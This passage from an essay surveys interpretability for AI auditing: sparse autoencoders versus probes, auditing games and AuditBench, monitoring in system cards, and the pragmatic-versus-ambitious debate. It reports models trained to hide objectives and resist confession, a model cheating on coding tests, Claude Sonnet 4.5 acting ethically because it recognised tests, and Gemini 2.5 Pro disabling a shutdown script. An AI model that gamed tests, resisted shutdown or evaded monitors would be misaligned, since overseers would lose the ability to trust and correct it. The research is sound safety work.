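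This is fairly good evidence that interpretability can help find an unknown objective. But Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agent, which may have made the agent unusually good at it. Semantic search is a strong alternative, at least for an auditor who has the training data.

### Would a public dictionary have found it?

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They successfully trained it to withstand questioning. In the original game, the model had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when made to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when made to describe the assistant in the third person. Both tricks almost completely failed on the new model.

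They then used an SAE that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained on the ordinary Llama model. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn, one was also active when the model mentioned a country's population for no reason, used needless decimal places or told the user to vote, all of which were biases from the documents. It was active on the documents themselves too. This suggests that the model had connected these very different habits, and that an SAE can detect the connection without being trained on the altered model.

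Sheshadri and colleagues were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor. In the ordinary Llama model, it responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, and only sometimes to text about machine learning. An auditor who relied on a label such as "chemistry" would probably have skipped the feature. The researchers recognised its importance partly because they already knew the list of biases.

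### An audit benchmark with 56 models

A test with a single hidden objective can happen to suit one tool, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 target models with 14 different behaviours for *AuditBench*. One target flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The team included two researchers from the University of Freiburg and people from Anthropic and its fellows programme.

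They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, the stricter of which penalised confessions directly. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, using one extra tool at a time, and made ten guesses about the behaviour. It had 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

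| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the auditor has started, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the replies, so the agent didn't have to write good prompts itself. None of the three best tools uses the target's internals.

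SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of target model. They did help with one model, which expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with SAEs, where features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But on the same model, two of the prompting tools succeeded 15 times, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, succeeded 14 times.

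In another case, the target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The SAE provided a good clue, since features for the input and output formats of programming contests were active, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never looked for cheating. A better investigator might have used the clue, so the benchmark partly measures the agent's skill.

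The SAE was also not ideal. Goodfire had built it for a single layer of the ordinary Llama model, and its output was so long and noisy that Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter it heavily for the agent. They warn that narrow training of this kind may leave unusually clear traces inside a model, so real misaligned aims could be harder to find.

Steering the target model towards honesty did harm because the model then often claimed to have faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

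No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and given the stricter training against confessing.

### What developers use

Anthropic uses SAEs in its safety assessments. It describes the assessments in system cards, the reports that companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

- For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic monitored feature activity to follow up cases where the model had deceived by leaving something out.
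- For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles as "practical tools for investigating model behavior".
- For Claude Mythos Preview, it trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through a version of that model. The features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card.

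Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor Mythos Preview's training on a large scale. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and checked features for deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and awareness of being tested. Safety researchers had a similar use in mind when they began working on SAEs. The Opus 4.7 system card also has a section on monitoring the model's internals for signs of concerning behaviour.

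OpenAI's best-documented recent use of interpretability is closer to ordinary probing. OpenAI added "activation classifiers" to GPT-5.6 to detect people using the model for cyberattacks, a known target for which a company can collect examples. It also monitors every use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, to catch misaligned behaviour. OpenAI relies mainly on the model's own alignment and treats this monitoring as an extra layer of protection. Such monitoring doesn't have to use activations, because another model can review what the first one writes and does.

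These reports show that companies consider internal methods worth using. They are much weaker evidence that SAEs revealed problems other tools would have missed, because a system card is not a controlled comparison. Anthropic has started to test the audits themselves. In a 2026 study, it trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage its work and used them in another blind auditing game. It had not trained these models to evade the audit, so even a perfect result would be little evidence that the audit could catch a model that tried to hide.

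Universities contributed to these tools, but their share is hard to isolate. Academics developed probing years before companies used activation classifiers for safety. Activation oracles have a more recent link to the fellowships. Adam Karvonen, the former MATS scholar, was first author on the paper about them, and his co-author Subhash Kantamneni had co-led the sparse-probing study at MIT. The SAEs in the system cards come more directly from Anthropic's own research, which drew on older academic work on sparse coding.

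The auditing game also influenced practice. Its methods informed Anthropic's later audits of the models it releases, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

### When is an SAE worth using?

When the target is known and labelled examples exist, the evidence favours probes over SAEs. That evidence covers over 100 datasets, a realistic safety task and hundreds of concepts in AxBench. Better SAEs could narrow the gap, but a company choosing a monitor for harmful requests would need a good reason to start with an SAE instead of a probe, which is simpler.

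There is limited evidence that SAEs are the right choice whenever the target is unknown. They helped researchers notice question marks in a dataset and helped an agent notice a bias against regulation. But an auditor without labels can also talk to the model or search its training data, and across the 56 models, prompting with a helper worked much better than SAEs.

The case for SAEs is strongest when the model also resists questioning, as the Llama replication did, and the auditor has an SAE trained on that model, as Anthropic did in the original game. AuditBench included models that resist questioning but did not test SAEs trained on those models. A fairer test would be to train new SAEs on some of its hardest targets and give them to one group of skilled human auditors, while a second group used only prompts and a third used ordinary probes for common kinds of misbehaviour.

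University groups could run that experiment on small open models, but for the largest commercial ones, only the developer has the weights, the training data and usually the computing power to make such a dictionary.

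## What do critics and defenders of the academic work argue?

Researchers who agree that probes usually beat SAEs at detecting harmful requests disagree about what follows. Some conclude that people worried about AI should work on something other than interpretability. Google DeepMind's team kept studying models but changed its goals. Others want the field to be more ambitious, or think scientists shouldn't have to justify their curiosity with practical uses.

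### Does interpretability reduce risk at all?

The best-known sceptical essay, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, came out in August 2023, before most of the academic growth. It responded to Neel Nanda's list of ways the research might make AI safer, such as auditing models for deception or predicting what future systems will do. Segerie objected that people were using one research programme to justify many different aims, and he thought each aim would be better served by a method chosen for it. Someone who wants to detect deception, he argued, should compare all the ways of doing so and has no particular reason to expect reverse-engineering to be the best.

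Segerie also complained that researchers mostly used interpretability to explain behaviour after the fact and had predicted little with it. He considered conceptual advances more urgent, and warned that insights useful for safety could make models more capable. He admitted that he had erred towards overly strong claims to start a discussion.

Segerie's main complaint has held up fairly well, since SAEs mostly did worse in later comparisons with methods chosen for the task. His worry that interpretability research could advance AI capabilities has at least one concrete example. According to Orgad and colleagues, the discovery of induction heads showed what an older family of models lacked, and this directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. They list this as a success, though Segerie could count it as a harm.

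In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and blamed a flawed assumption at the field's foundation. Their newsletter version says that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The AI Frontiers version says, more accurately, that the company's researchers had deprioritised SAEs.

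Richard Ngo replied under Segerie's post that this was the wrong way to reason about new scientific research, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is true of many breakthroughs, but the same argument could be made for almost any research, so it gives a funder no reason to prefer SAEs to something else.

A forum post, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, has a more specific reply. It concedes that a model could in principle hide deception so well that nobody could tell it from harmless randomness in the weights. But it argues that training finds only algorithms that a network can learn, and that those are unlikely to be as well hidden as a message in a good cipher. If so, the mathematical limit may not apply to real models, and only experiments can show how much researchers can find.

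Some sceptics are less categorical. In a forum dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant calls current work very far from useful because it fails to explain much of how well models perform, but adds that it is hard to be very confident that a new field won't work. Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, makes a similar point when addressing people who see AI as engineering and would rather improve models than analyse them. He thinks it may be reasonable for them to wait and see, but that they should then hope somebody else is trying the alternative. This is a good argument for having some interpretability research, but it doesn't show how much a field should have, or whether hundreds of workshop papers are too many.

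### DeepMind changes its strategy

In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team would work directly on problems that matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The team asked researchers in companies and universities who share its goals to do the same.

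The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. The possibility that a model might behave well only to pass tests motivated much of the safety argument for SAEs. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic calculated the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When the group subtracted that direction from the model's activations as it ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

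In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed how simple the approach was. One pair of prompts was enough, SAEs did no better, and the researchers didn't need anything close to a full understanding of the model.

Google DeepMind wants other projects to work in a similar way:

1. Choose a goal that would help with AGI, such as stopping future models from acting differently when someone tests them.
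2. Since nobody can study future models yet, find a "proxy task", an objective test on a current model that tracks progress towards the goal. Here, it could be to suppress the behaviour in a model that already shows it.
3. Try the cheapest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. Develop a new method only if these fail.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning and changing its instructions, without examining its activations. The team had studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in a setting where it sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This could have been a sign of self-preservation, but the researchers found confusion in its written reasoning about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

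They also criticized their own work on SAEs. For much of 2024 they reduced reconstruction error at a given sparsity without knowing how low the error had to be before an SAE became useful for anything. They say they learned far more once they tried SAEs on particular tasks.

This advice is partly encouraging for universities, because simple methods need less computing power. But the team doesn't consider GPT-2 small or toy models good places for open-ended exploration, because it thinks they are so far from frontier models that a researcher could easily end up studying quirks that don't carry over. The team thinks projects on such models can still be great, but they need an especially convincing link to a real goal. That link would be hard to show for many of the academic papers on small models.

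The team also concedes that its goals and plans matter less to someone who simply wants to understand networks, though it would still want that person to check insights with objective tests. It therefore advises academics who share its safety goals on how to pursue them, but doesn't try to persuade the many who never had those goals.

The pragmatists' favourite example also gives their critics some support, because Lindsey's group didn't begin with a proxy task. According to DeepMind, the project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the model blackmailed more. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful at the end of a project but not particularly helpful during it. DeepMind replies that his group is more likely than most to find something important because it has unusually good judgement, early access to new models and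 private training data. If that is right, open-ended exploration works best inside companies, which reverses the usual division of labour between companies and universities.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. One technique makes a model begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is" and lets it continue. A commenter on the announcement expects this to stop working as models get better at noticing the trick, so success today may be weak evidence about future systems. The commenter would rather train a model to know about the trick and test the technique on that model. DeepMind prefers to study behaviour that arises in real models when it can find any, because models trained artificially to show a behaviour have their own quirks. But it accepts that proxy tasks can mislead, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now".

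### Why aim for full understanding?

A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended ambitious interpretability, as his personal opinion, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares simpler methods to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He argues that this would be especially useful if a model were scheming, because its behaviour might fit several explanations.

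His other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working.

Gao disputes the common criticism that ambitious research has no way to measure progress, and describes two kinds of test. In one, researchers replace a model's activations with those predicted from explanations of its features, then check whether the model performs as well as before. In the other, they apply very strict forms of patching to a circuit. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao thinks the way forward is to make the tests gradually stricter.

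He also offers some evidence of progress. The 26 attention heads in the indirect-object circuit have 64 channels each, for a total of 1,664. Gao's group has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The group also used a harder test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over general training text rather than over similar sentences.

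However, the group got these small circuits by training new models designed to be easier to interpret. Gao guessed that it could extend the technique to existing models, but it hadn't yet done so.

A commenter on Gao's post argues that full understanding is impossible because an AI learns more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, the commenter says, because a person could be certain of an answer only after ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Gao could settle for answers that are more reliable than those from simpler methods. The commenter doubts that even this is easy, given complications such as backup heads, and asks how this goal would differ from pragmatic interpretability.

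Another commenter gives a reason for ambitious research that may be better than Gao's own. If developers repeatedly use a simple signal, such as a deception probe, to decide which training methods to keep, they will tend to favour models whose deception the probe misses. Someone who understood the model more deeply might see what had gone wrong and fix the cause. The commenter thinks ambitious research would therefore be much more useful if it succeeded, but it would have to succeed in time.

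### Curiosity with and without a purpose

David Bau, who runs the NDIF service, responded to DeepMind's announcement in a talk at the NeurIPS workshop that month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to glassmaking in Venice around 1600, where craftsmen made spectacles, which were very useful. Galileo ground Murano glass into better lenses for a telescope and first used it to show the Venetian Senate distant ships. Then, with no practical reason, he pointed it at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter.

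Bau believes AI offers a similar opportunity. For the first time, people have a second example of intelligence, and they can take it apart to study what thinking or belief is.

A reader objected that Galileo had been working on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the text. In the corrected example, a scientist who already has an important question takes up a new instrument, developed in a practical trade, that might answer it. That is fairly close to the kind of exploration DeepMind recommends.

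A commenter on DeepMind's announcement makes a broader case for curiosity-driven research, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Such examples leave out the curious people who found nothing. Another commenter points out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that people now worry about.

Orgad and colleagues cite Bau for the claim that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. In his talk, Bau goes further and says researchers should follow their curiosity even when there is no practical reason to. A safety funder might accept the first claim, since it leaves open the prospect of useful results later, but the second offers the funder no such prospect.

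Bau divides his laboratory's research into detecting deception, helping people understand and learn from AI, and basic science. DeepMind's change of strategy will bring more work on deception, but Bau would put helping people first, even though safety grants have paid for some of his group's work.

### Judging research by what people do with it

Orgad and colleagues, most of them at universities, want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it enables. They call a study actionable if its findings guide an action that serves a goal outside interpretability and that people would not have taken otherwise. They rate studies on how precisely the action is described and how well it is tested. A claim that a result "could inform safety research" would score low on both.

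They put the indirect-object study and ACDC in the group that recommends no specific action, but consider such exploratory work essential. They place Anthropic's audit of Claude at the other end of the scale, along with a study that found new chess concepts in the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. They list safety as one use, alongside better performance, medical decisions and regulation.

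Researchers also disagree about what "actionable" means. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) proposes four mathematical symmetries and suggests that the models satisfying them are the ones a given person can interpret. This definition is based on the user and the model, while Orgad and colleagues base theirs on the decision.

Orgad and colleagues blame much of the problem on publishing. A conference can accept a paper for a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a demonstration of its usefulness as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, researchers have to show that a new method improves results on established benchmarks, but interpretability has no equally clear signal of success.

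People with different views of the field agree that it rewards the wrong things, but they want different changes. Gao says nobody wants to write a paper whose results look no more impressive than the last one's, even if the test was much stricter, and wants more credit for rigour. DeepMind says researchers, including its own, are biased towards fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques, and wants people to try simple methods first. Orgad and colleagues want more credit for applications.

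### What the figures on usefulness measure

Orgad and colleagues support their case with reviews from the 2025 workshop on Actionable Interpretability, where 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who explicitly called the work insufficiently actionable. They also cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas rather than for changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models. Mosbach is also an author of the position paper, so the study isn't independent of it.

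The 21.8% is hard to interpret even as a measure of usefulness. It includes any paper that at least one reviewer objected to, so it depends on how many reviewers each paper had. If three reviewers each objected independently to 8% of papers, about 22% of papers would have at least one objection. But people who submit to a workshop on this subject have presumably tried to make their work actionable, so objections could be more common elsewhere. Reviewers may also have had doubts they didn't write down.

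The figure for reviewers' objections doesn't measure whether researchers have abandoned safety goals. A paper that uses SAE features to speed up a search engine could satisfy every reviewer without having any connection to safety. An early study of how models represent deception might draw an objection because it proposes no action, even if it was written solely to improve safety. The figure also can't show a decline, because it covers a single year and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

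The citation study has similar limits. If a company changed its training to improve performance, the change would count as evidence of practical influence, though a safety researcher might regret it. A laboratory that adopted a monitoring method without announcing it wouldn't appear in the citations.

### What the disagreement comes down to

The two main camps overlap more than their titles suggest. Nanda and Bau had both co-authored the January 2025 research agenda by Sharkey and colleagues. DeepMind says that ambitious reverse-engineering isn't useless and shouldn't stop, and Gao thanks Nanda for comments on his draft. The camps disagree largely about how many people should do each kind of work. DeepMind suspects that too many people do curiosity-driven science simply because they enjoy it.

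Part of the disagreement is about time. DeepMind wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five, in case AGI arrives that soon. Suppose an ambitious project would take 12 years, and a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI takes longer than that. To be equally worthwhile, the project would need a payoff more than three times as large as that of a project sure to finish before AGI but otherwise equally likely to succeed. One of Gao's supporters also uses a ten-year timeframe, but hopes that AI systems will do much of the work. DeepMind adds that it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, so longer timelines would reduce the disagreement but not end it.

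Whether partial understanding is enough depends on the task. To show that a model misbehaves, an auditor needs only one convincing case, and the work on Sonnet 4.5 could supply that without a full explanation. Showing that a model has no hidden aims would require the auditor to know that nothing was missed, which is much closer to what Gao wants. Orgad and colleagues call that kind of verification largely unsolved, even for open models.

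The Sonnet case also shows the limits of partial understanding. Several steering directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it blackmail anyone. DeepMind says a direction could add misaligned ideas instead of removing awareness of the test, although it doesn't believe this happened here. To rule this out, researchers would need to know more about what the direction does.

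There is less evidence on whether general science helps safety work. Two researchers supervised by DeepMind were using SAEs to study false answers when they found features that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. DeepMind thinks this mattered more as evidence that SAEs can turn up unexpected things than for what it revealed about false answers. By that reasoning, a study with no safety purpose can help if it tests a method that safety researchers use, though its findings about one small model are less likely to matter. General science can also have other benefits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists explaining decisions when the law requires it and understanding what AI has learned about DNA and proteins.

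The argument about universities is mostly about access to resources. DeepMind acknowledges that it has frontier models, their training data and a lot of computing power. One commenter thinks proxy tasks suit a large laboratory particularly well, because it has the resources to work through a series of them. Gao's plan to understand small models rigorously before moving to bigger ones could suit a university better, since it depends more on patience than on having the newest model. Another commenter has proposed a laboratory that would start with one-layer models. DeepMind's own advice, to do what one is comparatively good at, might therefore lead some academics towards the ambitious work that DeepMind has moved away from.

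But academics have options besides toy models and frontier ones. DeepMind notes that standard methods often work on new problems where nobody has properly tried them, and a student can try them with an open-weight model. Universities can also test companies' methods without having a product to defend.

The field had not settled the matter when Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned their debate for the July 2026 ICML workshop. Arcuschin Moreno had used the pragmatic approach himself, in a project that DeepMind cites as an example of well-grounded exploration. Both sides aim for safety, at least as DeepMind and Gao present them. Segerie asks whether people with that aim should be doing interpretability at all, but that isn't one of the two positions in the workshop's description.
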